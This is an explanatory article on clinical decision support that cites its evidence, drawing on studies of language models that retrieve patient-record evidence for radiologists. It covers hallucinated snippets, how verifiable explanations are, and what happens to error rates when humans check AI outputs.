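# Sourced predictions in clinical decision support: why a model's output should point to evidence a radiologist can check

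## What is a sourced prediction, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A sourced prediction is a computer model's output together with the specific text or image region offered as evidence for it. It is a form of clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians make decisions by giving them patient-specific information or recommendations. In radiology, the source lets the radiologist examine and judge the evidence offered for a prediction, which she couldn't do if the model gave only the prediction.

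Suppose a radiologist reading an emergency CT scan of the head suspects intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The patient's notes record recent surgery in the posterior fossa, the compartment at the back of the skull that holds the cerebellum and brainstem. They also list anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting. This example comes from *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) searched patient notes for evidence bearing on a suspected diagnosis. Radiologists graded this pair of facts "Very Useful" because brain surgery inevitably leaves some blood behind and anticoagulants raise the risk of more.

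If software displays only "haemorrhage risk high", the radiologist can defer to it or ignore it, with only the software's general track record to help her choose. If it also links to the operation note and the medication list, she can check the evidence. She might find that the operation took place nine days ago and that the patient took the anticoagulant this morning. Or she might find that the operation was in 2011 and that a doctor stopped the drug last month, in which case the prediction deserves much less weight. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review by Durak, Bagci and colleagues, compares a prediction without such links to a pathology report consisting only of the words "Malignant, confidence: 94%", which few doctors would consider enough to operate on.

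Ahsan and colleagues separate evidence that a patient is at risk of a condition from signs that the patient has it. Surgery and anticoagulants are only evidence that this patient is at risk of bleeding, while an earlier report of acute haemorrhage in the posterior fossa would be a sign. The radiologist still has to check the scan for blood, but the history affects how suspicious they should be of a faint bright patch.

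### Why the history often goes unread

A radiologist interprets the images and writes a report for the clinician who ordered them, usually without having met the patient. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, an illustrated essay on radiologists' mistakes, describes the request form as often the only way to obtain the patient's history, and warns that this makes radiologists likely to miss complications of surgery. In one case, the form for a man who had undergone surgery for oesophageal cancer included no reminder to look for complications. The radiologists described the expected postoperative changes but did not mention an abnormal opening between his windpipe and oesophagus.

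Request forms can give radiologists very little information. In *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department*, Parillo, Calabrese and colleagues (2025) graded 2,908 requests for head CT from the first four months of 2022. They found 79% inadequate, and 76% contained no diagnostic question such as "rule out stroke". One common type of inadequate request read "head CT for traumatic brain injury on novel oral anticoagulants". The requests came from one hospital and one radiologist graded them, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Head CT referrals in that department also rose 2.4-fold between 2008 and 2023. *Long-term trends and projections of CT and MRI utilization* cites a 2025 workforce census that reported a 32% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the United Kingdom.

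The fuller history is in the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, reports and orders. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at the emergency departments of one Wisconsin health system. The median per patient rose from 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006 to 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. Reading that many words at 250 a minute would take nearly four hours. Almost one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals.

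Patterson and colleagues estimate that emergency physicians have a few minutes at most for this reading. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* (Rotenstein and Molina, 2024) discusses measurements from 79 emergency physicians, who spent a median of 6.82 minutes in the record per patient encounter. Most of the radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Use of and Perceived Need for Patient Data Access* wanted more clinical information when interpreting images, but the time needed to get it deterred them.

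Much of the text is also repetition. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, checked 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Such runs accounted for 50.1% of all the words, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. The method misses paraphrase, so the true figure is probably higher. Steinkamp and colleagues explain that clinicians copy old text forward because that is the main way to keep an important fact visible in a record that few people have time to read. Copying also repeats mistakes. For example, "on anticoagulants" could recur in forty notes when only one note records that the drug was stopped.

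There is some evidence, however, that radiologists do read the history when it is within easy reach. Haygood, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology*, watched five radiologists at a Texas cancer centre where the record was available at the reading workstation. The radiologists opened 285 documents for 62 reports, or 4.6 per report. Haygood and colleagues expected less of this in a general emergency department, where fewer old documents may be available. The radiologists cited only 3 of the 285 documents, so a clinician who received one of the reports could not have told which parts of the record lay behind it. Missing sources are therefore a problem in radiologists' reports as well as in software.

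In most of the studies in a systematic review, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, radiologists interpreted images more accurately and reported with more confidence when they had clinical information. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes a study closer to the haemorrhage case, in which three neuroradiologists analysed 2,000 consecutive head CT scans from emergency departments. Additional data from the health record influenced the interpretations.

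### How much harm diagnostic errors do

In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) built a risk score from evidence in patient notes. They motivate their work with an estimate that diagnostic error causes around 795,000 serious harms a year in the United States, which comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023). A serious harm here means death or permanent disability, and an error means a diagnosis that doctors missed or made late.

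Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated these cases indirectly. For each dangerous disease, they multiplied the number of new cases each year by the share that doctors miss and by the share in which a miss leads to serious harm. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a 17.5% error rate give about 166,000 errors, and a serious-harm rate of 9.8% of all cases gives about 94,000 people harmed. They did this for fifteen diseases in three groups (vascular events, infections and cancers) and used average error rates for the other diseases in each group, which brought the total to 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical research had attributed 75.8% of serious harms to these three groups, so dividing 603,000 by 0.758 gives 795,000 across all diseases. That total includes about 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, and its plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000.

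In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) accept the general message but doubt the headline figure. They point out that the whole calculation depends on one average, the 30.8% of diagnostic errors that end in serious harm. That average comes from five studies with a total of 374 harmed patients. Two of the five were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are probably more likely to recall the serious ones. They also object to counting secondary diagnoses equally with the main one, since a missed disease that killed or disabled a patient would probably appear as the main diagnosis. With main diagnoses only, the total falls to 549,000, which they think is nearer the truth. They would also write that errors "contributed to" these harms rather than "caused" them, because in at least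 some cases it is hard to judge whether the patient would have fared differently without the error.

Newman-Toker and colleagues cite agreement with two systematic reviews, one of which covers emergency departments, as support for their findings. That support is weaker than it looks because the emergency review's estimate of deaths goes back to a single death among 503 patients in a Canadian study, according to a complaint in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians.

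Half a million is probably the safer figure to use, and it is an upper limit on what sourced predictions could address because it covers every care setting and every reason for a missed diagnosis, including tests that nobody ordered. A tool that finds evidence in the notes can only help when the clinician missed evidence that was already there. McInerney and colleagues cite research that traces many diagnostic errors to failures in passing on information, but they don't say how many.

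### What a language model adds, and what it can get wrong

Language models are attractive for this job because they can search notes for a condition without special training on it and state what they find in a sentence. The result is an evidence snippet, a short piece of text that bears on a diagnosis. A snippet can be extractive, meaning copied word for word from the record, or abstractive, meaning written by the model. The snippet in the haemorrhage case, "Recent fossa surgery and now on anti-coagulants", is abstractive and much quicker to read than the notes behind it.

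Abstractive evidence may include hallucinations, which are model-generated content that the source does not contain. Ahsan and colleagues report that, in another search for evidence of intracranial haemorrhage, the model produced "patient has a brain tumor" although the note mentioned no tumour. A radiologist would have had good reason to take that seriously. Extractive evidence cannot be hallucinated because it is copied from the record, but a copied sentence may still be out of date or irrelevant.

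Another risk is automation bias, the reader's tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. A radiologist who sees "haemorrhage risk high" above two links may feel that the checking has already been done and never open the links. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that an explanation can sometimes strengthen misplaced trust in a prediction, particularly when the explanation is visually persuasive.

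### What an output can point to

The haemorrhage example points to passages in the patient's record. Such passages concern this patient, and a radiologist can check them by reading.

An output can also point to a region of the image. On a head scan, for example, a draft report might link the word "haemorrhage" to an outline around a bright patch beside the surgical site. Linking a phrase to its place in the image is called grounding. A heatmap is a colour overlay that marks the areas a method credits with influencing the model's output. It is less precise than an outline and may cover much of the brain.

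Some systems offer a similar past case, such as an earlier patient whose scan after posterior fossa surgery looked much the same and who turned out to be bleeding. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* tested such software on chest CT scans of patients with diffuse lung disease. The software searched for material relevant to each scan and linked to the matching article in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Because a past case is evidence by analogy, its value depends on how closely it resembles the current one. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* therefore advises radiologists to check whether the stored cases represent the relevant patient population.

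Published literature is the most general kind of source. For the haemorrhage case, it might be a paper on how often patients bleed when they take anticoagulants after brain surgery. Radiologists already look such things up themselves. In *Impact of an online reference system*, for example, four readers used the reference work STATdx to diagnose rare or atypical abdominal tumours. A model that cites literature would do this search for them.

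An argument about a patient often needs more than one of these. "This patient takes an anticoagulant" is a fact from the record, while "anticoagulants make bleeding more likely" is a general claim from the literature. A system that links only to the medication list relies on the radiologist to know the general claim. This works for anticoagulants but less well for a drug she doesn't know.

### Existence, support and dependence

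People who call a prediction "sourced" may mean any of three things, and a system can deliver one without the others.

The weakest requirement is that the source exists. The operation note is in the record, and it does describe posterior fossa surgery. For every snippet, Ahsan and colleagues first asked their radiologists whether the evidence was present in the note. The invented brain tumour fails this requirement because it does not appear in the note.

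A source may exist and still not support the claim. It supports the claim if a competent reader would accept the claim on its basis. Support varies in strength, and a link on a screen doesn't show how strong it is. The radiologists' second question was about relevance to the diagnosis, and their answers show how much it varies. For small vessel disease, a disorder of the brain's smallest arteries, the model cited the patient's risk of endocarditis, an infection of the heart lining, which the radiologists called not useful. For air inside the skull, it cited a motorcycle accident, which they graded as a weak correlation because an accident makes a head injury more likely and a head injury can let air in. For a suspected infarction, tissue death from a blocked artery, it found a calcified clot in a brain artery. This was useful, but it wasn't decisive because calcium suggests the clot had been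 there a long time.

The third property, which researchers call faithfulness, is that the model's output depended on the source. Suppose the software predicted "haemorrhage risk high" because of the patient's age, then cited the surgery and the anticoagulants as the reason. Both facts would be true and support the conclusion, but the model would have given the same answer without them. The system that Ahsan and colleagues tested could have this problem, because the model first answers yes or no on the risk and then explains why in reply to a second prompt. McInerney and colleagues instead compute the risk from the snippets, so each snippet's contribution to the score can be measured.

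A model's prediction can also depend on evidence that doesn't support it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes models that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by relying on the drains doctors insert to treat them. A heatmap centred on the drain would accurately show what such a model relied on, and would give a radiologist good reason to distrust the model.

A radiologist can read the note to check whether the cited evidence exists and supports the prediction. To find out whether the prediction depends on that evidence, somebody has to test the model, for instance by deleting the surgery and the anticoagulants from the notes and seeing whether the predicted risk falls.

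## Why would checkable evidence make a prediction safer?

The case for sourced predictions rests on checks that a radiologist can make for herself by reading what the output cites. The argument runs as follows:

- Models make mistakes about individual patients.
- A model's average accuracy does not tell the radiologist which patients these are.
- Checking a cited fact is often quicker than redoing the diagnosis.
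- A radiologist who checks the fact can reject a wrong output.
- Sourced outputs therefore lead to fewer errors than outputs without a source.

A model that is right about 90% of patients is wrong about 100 in every 1,000, and a radiologist can't tell from that average which 100. Some systems also estimate the uncertainty for each patient, which can flag doubtful cases. But *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions that a model may assign a high probability to an incorrect prediction.

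The other premises are empirical. Nobody disputes that models make mistakes, but it is less certain that a radiologist can check the evidence quickly, because that depends on how many links there are and how long the linked notes are.

Whether a check exposes a wrong output depends on where the mistake lies. In the haemorrhage example, the radiologist could see from the medication list that a doctor had stopped the anticoagulant last month. But if the software cited two true facts and overlooked a third, the radiologist would find nothing wrong on the cited pages.

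The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that the radiologist opens the links and that she does not reject many correct outputs along with the wrong ones.

### A simple model of the final error rate

A short formula makes it easier to see how much these assumptions matter. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the chance that the reader corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reader spoils a right one by overruling it. Then:

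final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the wrong outputs the reader accepts, and the second covers the right outputs she overrules. The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 patients and *e* = 0.10, so the model is wrong about 100 patients and right about 900.

| | *d* | *f* | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
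| No source | 0.20 | 0.02 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| A source that the reader really checks | 0.70 | 0.02 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| A source that only persuades | 0.15 | 0.01 | 85 | 9 | 94 |

Without a source, the reader corrects 20 of the model's 100 mistakes but adds 18 of her own, leaving 98. A source she actually checks halves the errors. The persuasive source also lowers the total, from 98 to 94, even though she accepts five more wrong outputs than she did without a source. The total falls because she is less willing to overrule the model in general, and the model is usually right.

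The small drop in total errors may not mean that the persuasive source helped, because the formula counts every error equally. If the five extra errors are missed haemorrhages and the nine she no longer makes would have led only to unnecessary repeat scans, patients are probably worse off.

The example also shows the difference between general trust and trust that tracks correctness. The reader accepts 962 of the 1,000 outputs when there is no source, 976 when the source persuades her, and 912 when she checks, so she accepts the fewest outputs in the safest arrangement. A survey finding that doctors trust a tool more once it displays its evidence would therefore not show that the tool has become safer. General trust lowers both *d* and *f*, while trust that tracks correctness raises *d* and keeps *f* low.

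The reader improves on the model only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a 10% error rate, she has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to make a correct one wrong. Experiments with radiologists can measure both probabilities, but the formula alone doesn't determine which of the three cases a real tool will resemble.

### Verification as the test of an explanation

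Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only insofar as it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system says whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it and check the answer within seconds. The person and the system together can then be more accurate than either would be alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person.

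Unlike the path, most explanations don't let a person verify the answer. Suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence is positive, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this kind of explanation "plausible but wrong". Highlighting works well for a question such as where Einstein was born, because a sentence from a trusted source that names the town is enough to verify the answer.

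Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people who saw the AI's explanations did no better than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was more accurate. In three more, the pair did better than either alone, but showing people just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score achieved this too. The pair also did better than either alone in the remaining five, the only comparisons in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification.

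The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results had appeared. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and reading questions, which have definite answers. The only comparison about treating patients involved sepsis, and it was among the failures.

The haemorrhage example falls between the film review and Einstein's birthplace. The radiologist can check the cited facts against the operation note and the medication list and judge whether they support a high risk, but only the scan can show whether the patient is bleeding.

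In this example, checking the evidence is also better at supporting a prediction than at refuting one. If the link leads to a drug that a doctor stopped last month, the radiologist knows that the cited reason is bad, but the patient may still be bleeding. Fok and Weld call this "right for the wrong reason". They point out that the reader may reject a correct answer, and that even if she doesn't, she saves no time because she has to work the problem out from scratch. A prediction of "haemorrhage risk low" is even harder to verify, because no single passage can prove that the rest of the record contains nothing worrying.

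Partial verification may still be enough. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90% of the path would help people with the maze because it makes checking much easier. By the same reasoning, two links that confirm the surgery and the anticoagulant are useful even though the radiologist must still interpret the scan.

Someone who notices a mistake must also find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine a system that chooses among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with this help, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. In the formula, *d* is therefore the chance of noticing the mistake multiplied by the chance of then finding the right answer. The second chance matters mainly for open questions, such as what is causing a patient's headaches, because rejecting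 the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. Even if the software based its prediction on the patient's age and cited the surgery only afterwards, the radiologist could still confirm the surgery and draw the right conclusion from it. Faithfulness matters more to whoever decides whether the hospital should use the software, since a model that relies mainly on age will probably go wrong with young patients who have just had surgery.

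Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate trust, accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a person is 60% accurate and a system is 99.999% accurate. Deferring to the system is sensible, yet under that definition it is inappropriate whenever the system is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what she could know at the time. By that standard, a radiologist who reads both notes, finds them current and agrees that the risk is high has trusted the prediction appropriately even if the patient turns out not to be bleeding.

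### The case for validation instead

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues for testing a system thoroughly on many different populations instead of asking it to explain each output. The paper compares such a system to acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still disagree about how the drug works, but doctors prescribe it with confidence because randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

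Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes one problem with explanations, the "interpretability gap". A heatmap marks an area of the image as important without showing what about that area mattered. The clinician has to guess, and she is likely to assume that the model relied on whatever she finds important there. For example, if the overlay covers the surgical site on a head scan, a radiologist who suspects a haemorrhage will probably take it to mean blood, though the model may have responded to the hole in the skull.

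Another complaint is that nobody knows how good the explanations are. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post, quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who write that explanations "have no performance guarantees" and that researchers rarely test them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of radiology research from 2016 to 2021 that supports this. Of 179 deep learning studies that included some form of explanation, only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

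Holm calls the position that validation is enough the "Validation View" and cites the philosopher Alex John London (2019) in support of it. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and that they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors badly astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to recur, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

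London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing deserves more confidence than a plausible explanation of why something should work. Hospitals that choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will miss more disease.

Explanations can also make doctors reject good predictions. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that clinicians may wrongly dismiss a model when its explanation conflicts with what they know. This would raise *f* in the formula, which matters a great deal because most outputs are right.

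These objections are strong against explanations of how a model works but much weaker against evidence from the patient's record. A radiologist who reads that a doctor stopped the anticoagulant last month can use that fact without understanding anything about the model. The comparison with acetaminophen supports such checks. Trials show that the drug works for most people, but a careful doctor still checks whether a patient has liver disease before prescribing it. Similarly, validation measures how well a model performs across a population, and a radiologist can check the note for facts about the individual patient.

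Validation also transfers less reliably for image models than for drugs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes mammography models that learned the characteristics of one manufacturer's images and performed worse on equipment from others. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the evidence it used to choose its software may therefore apply less well. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote worries about opaque models because opacity makes it harder to ensure that results will generalise and because it hinders good joint decisions by clinicians and machines.

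Holm wants explanations because patients take part in decisions about their care. He discusses an opaque system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The clinician may have good reason to believe the recommendation, but she can't tell the patient why this treatment is better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for decisions that don't involve this kind of deliberation. A radiologist reading an emergency scan is usually closer to those decisions, so his argument applies less to her than to the surgeon who later talks to the patient.

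Much of the criticism still holds despite the reply. The interpretability gap remains a problem for any source that marks a place in an image without a description of what is there. London's warning about accuracy also holds, because a link to the notes does not make up for a poor model. Suppose a hospital can choose between a tool without sources that is wrong for 10% of patients and a sourced tool that is wrong for 12%. With the values of *d* and *f* from the table, the tool without sources leads to 98 errors per 1,000 patients. The sourced tool leads to 54 if readers check the evidence and 111 if the evidence only persuades them. The hospital can't tell from the tool itself which result it will get.

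The critics are therefore right to demand trials, and those trials have to include the radiologists who read the images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations reduce errors, and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate the algorithm on its own.

### When the model is better than the reader

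Models already match or exceed expert physicians on some imaging tasks, so a human check may not always help. Suppose the model's error rate falls to 2%, or 20 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, while the reader stays as careful as in the best of the three cases (*d* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.02). She corrects 14 of the mistakes but changes about 20 right outputs to wrong ones, which leaves about 26 errors instead of the model's 20. With these values of *d* and *f*, her checking adds more errors than it removes once the model's error rate drops below about 2.8%.

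Experiments from 2025 suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with advice from a model that was 90% accurate. They reached only 76%, which means they overturned at least 15% of its right answers. They saw the model's accuracy and confidence, which gave them nothing to verify. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis, which found that collaboration tends to help where people outperform the AI and to hurt where the AI outperforms them.

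*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a similar result from medicine. Its system, g-AMIE, diagnosed more accurately than either of two control groups, and later review by primary care physicians did not reliably improve its diagnoses. The physicians had no dedicated training in this kind of oversight, so practice might change the result.

A source could still help with a very accurate model if it lowered *f*. A radiologist who doubts a correct warning is less likely to overrule it if she opens the link and sees that the surgery was recent. With *f* at 0.005 and the model still wrong about 2% of patients, about 11 errors per 1,000 would remain, roughly half as many as the model would make alone. This requires evidence that helps her recognise right outputs as well as wrong ones. A weak citation would make her more likely to overrule a correct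 warning.

The value of a check also depends on whether the reader and the model make mistakes about the same patients. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases. The clinician, using their own judgement, would catch at most 60 of the model's 75 mistakes, which limits *d* to 0.80 before haste or deference reduces it further.

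Evidence from the record can raise that limit when the clinician would have gone wrong for lack of information. A radiologist who didn't know that the patient took an anticoagulant can learn it from the link. Such evidence helps less when the case is hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite research on mammograms which found that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

Better models may also give people less reason to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker, neither careless nor biased, who decides how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. The benefit is proportional to the AI's error rate, so halving that rate halves the expected gain from opening a link, while the effort stays the same. At some point it becomes rational for the worker to stop checking, and a small change in circumstances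 can cause the switch.

Sources that are quick to read should delay this point by making checks quicker. But Huang and colleagues also find that a modest improvement in people's ability to check can lead them to hand over work they used to do themselves before they check well enough to make up for it. A radiologist who used to skim the notes might stop once the software supplies links, and then miss whatever it doesn't link to. Their model assumes that people intervene only when the AI is wrong, so it leaves out *f*, which is a serious omission when the AI is very accurate.

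Some researchers would rather divide the work between AI and radiologists than have one check the other. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies AI in radiology, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI suggestions (a low *d*) and sometimes discount valid ones (a high *f*). He and Eric Topol propose "role separation", and Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. For scans that AI handled alone, a source could help only someone who audited the result later. A tool that searches the notes while the radiologist interprets the images is a milder division of the work, and its sources let her check what it found.

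Another remedy is to show the evidence before the prediction. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI outputs. People relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and label, whereas showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The study did not test radiology, but radiology software could similarly display the operation note and the medication list without the words "haemorrhage risk high", so that the radiologist judges the risk before seeing the model's prediction. Amoei and colleagues recommend the same order for a different reason. Once the radiologist has recorded her own judgement, a disagreement with the model is a useful warning, and they would send the case to a second clinician to decide.

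## How can a model find evidence in patient notes, and how often is it real?

Searching a patient's notes for the name of a diagnosis misses most of the useful evidence. Before anyone diagnoses a brain tumour, the notes are more likely to mention new headaches or blurred vision than a tumour. *Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis* (McInerney, Dabiri and colleagues, 2020) measured this in records from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Radiologists tagged 1,840 sentences as relevant to particular diagnoses, and only 361 of them shared any words with the description of the diagnosis.

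### Learning from later diagnoses

McInerney and colleagues built a system in which a radiologist enters a suspected diagnosis and the software ranks the sentences in the patient's earlier notes by relevance. The usual way to train such software is to show it thousands of sentences that doctors have labelled, but labelling enough of them for every diagnosis would cost far too much. The team used the diagnosis codes that hospitals record anyway. Training worked as follows:

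1. The model receives a patient's notes up to a certain date, together with a diagnosis.
2. It gives each sentence a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
3. It combines the sentences into a weighted average and uses this to predict whether the code for that diagnosis appears later in the patient's record.
4. Training adjusts the model to improve the predictions, which should shift weight towards sentences that foreshadow the diagnosis.

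Once training is over, the software ignores the prediction and displays the sentences with the largest weights. The model represents each sentence *i* as a list of numbers *s*ᵢ and the diagnosis as another list *q*. The weight of the sentence is

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ · *q*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ · *q*)

The product *s*ᵢ · *q* is large when the sentence and the diagnosis match well, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

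About 20% of the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, compared with about 2% of all sentences in the notes, but a radiologist would still find four out of five of them irrelevant. The model's advantage over simple word matching is uncertain. When the team compared each method's top 20 sentences with ones that radiologists had marked beforehand, 14.4% of the model's sentences were relevant, compared with 8.5% of those from word matching. When radiologists judged the output directly, on other patients, the figures were 18.6% and 17.3%.

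The system's output is extractive, so its main weakness is irrelevant text and not hallucination.

### Asking in two steps

Ahsan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, replaced the trained ranking with two general-purpose language models, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct. These have about 11 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team could not use larger models run by outside companies because American privacy law and the hospital's policy ruled out sending patient notes to them.

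The software works through the notes one at a time, splitting long ones into pieces. It first gives the model the note and the question of whether the patient is at risk of the suspected diagnosis, with "yes" and "no" as the only choices. If the answer is "yes", it supplies the note again and prompts the model to explain why; otherwise it moves on. A similar pair of prompts covers whether the patient already has the condition and, if so, which signs of it the note contains. The radiologist sees the answers about risks and signs together.

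Asking for the decision and the explanation in one prompt is simpler than using two, but it made models less accurate in a test by Ahsan and colleagues. They paired each of 40 notes with a randomly chosen diagnosis that the patient did not have, so "no" was always the right answer. With one prompt, Flan-T5 answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. With two prompts, both models answered "no" for all 40.

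The explanations that came with the wrong answers were often absurd. One from Flan-T5 linked a heart catheter to a risk of diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance, because the catheter supposedly measured blood flow to the brain. One from Mistral-Instruct attributed a risk of pneumocephalus, or air inside the skull, to Tylenol, a cool bath, ice packs and a fan. In a related experiment, where the prompt included worked examples of good answers, the model's output suggested that a feeding tube in a patient's intestine could end up in the brain.

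A likely reason is that asking for an explanation works like a leading question. Flan-T5 had to reason step by step before it answered, so it first wrote about how the note might relate to the diagnosis, which led naturally to "yes". Ahsan and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind in the experiment with worked examples. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because the single prompt for Mistral-Instruct asked for the yes or no before the reasoning and still produced mostly wrong answers. The request for an explanation may itself push a model towards "yes", since there is more to write about a risk than about its absence.

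The perfect score with two prompts was for rejecting randomly chosen diagnoses, which is easier than rejecting the ones a radiologist would ask about because the scan had made them plausible. A model that outputs "no" more readily will also miss more real evidence. To estimate how much, the team had radiologists review the records of 20 patients and flag the earlier notes that contained evidence for later diagnoses. Of the 200 notes they flagged, Flan-T5 recognised 70.0% and Mistral-Instruct 58.2%, so Mistral-Instruct would have shown the radiologist nothing from more than 80 of them.

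### How three radiologists rated the evidence

Three neuroradiologists, with 25, 15 and 8 years of experience, judged the snippets the models found. The notes came from emergency patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital and from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from another Boston hospital. For each diagnosis, the radiologists imagined reading an emergency scan that had made them suspect it. They graded each snippet that was really in the note as not useful, weakly correlated, partially useful, useful or very useful.

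For comparison, Ahsan and colleagues used an older kind of search. A language model listed the risk factors for the diagnosis without seeing any patient data, and the search software then copied the 20 sentences from the notes that were closest in meaning to that list. The table combines the radiologists' ratings with the results of the test on the 200 flagged notes.

| | Useful evidence, MIMIC-III | Useful evidence, Brigham | Invented evidence | Flagged notes recognised |
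|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% | 58.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Older search | 34.4% | 39.7% | none, as it only copies | 80.4% |

The language models gave the radiologists more useful evidence for the amount they had to read, but the older search missed less. Mistral-Instruct was the most useful of the three but also missed the most notes. A hospital choosing among them would have to decide whether irrelevant text or missing facts are the bigger problem for its radiologists.

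The radiologists also preferred the language models' wording. In one case, a model returned a patient's history of heart attacks, stents, small strokes and aneurysms in three lines. The older search found the same history but surrounded it with a flu vaccination, an allergy to amoxicillin and empty form headings. The radiologists preferred the older search in three cases, including one where the copied passages pointed to a disease other than the one they had asked about.

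These percentages come from a small sample of 184 snippets from Flan-T5 and 135 from Mistral-Instruct, which the radiologists rated for only 16 combinations of patient and diagnosis. To save the radiologists time, the team left out any diagnosis with more than 20 pieces of evidence, and those are probably the cases where a busy reader most needs help. The three radiologists agreed fairly well about relevance (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the team measured this on only ten snippets about one patient.

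Ahsan and colleagues then used Mistral-Instruct as an automatic judge for 150 more combinations. It classed 8% to 9% of its own snippets and 9% to 15% of Flan-T5's as invented. The judge was unreliable at spotting inventions, so the safest conclusion is probably that between one in twenty and one in seven snippets were invented.

That rate is high for someone who reads several snippets at a time. If 4.9% of snippets are invented, independently of each other, a list of ten has about a 39% chance of containing at least one invented snippet. If 9.4% are invented, the chance is about 63%.

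### Histories that never happened

The invented evidence was often what a doctor would expect to find. In a search for chemoradiation necrosis (the death of brain tissue after combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy), Mistral-Instruct listed a history of the condition, which would have been highly relevant, but there was no such history in the record. In a search for demyelination (the loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres), Flan-T5 listed degeneration of the nerve fibres, and numbness and tingling in the arms and legs. These are all typical of patients with demyelination, but none of them was in the record.

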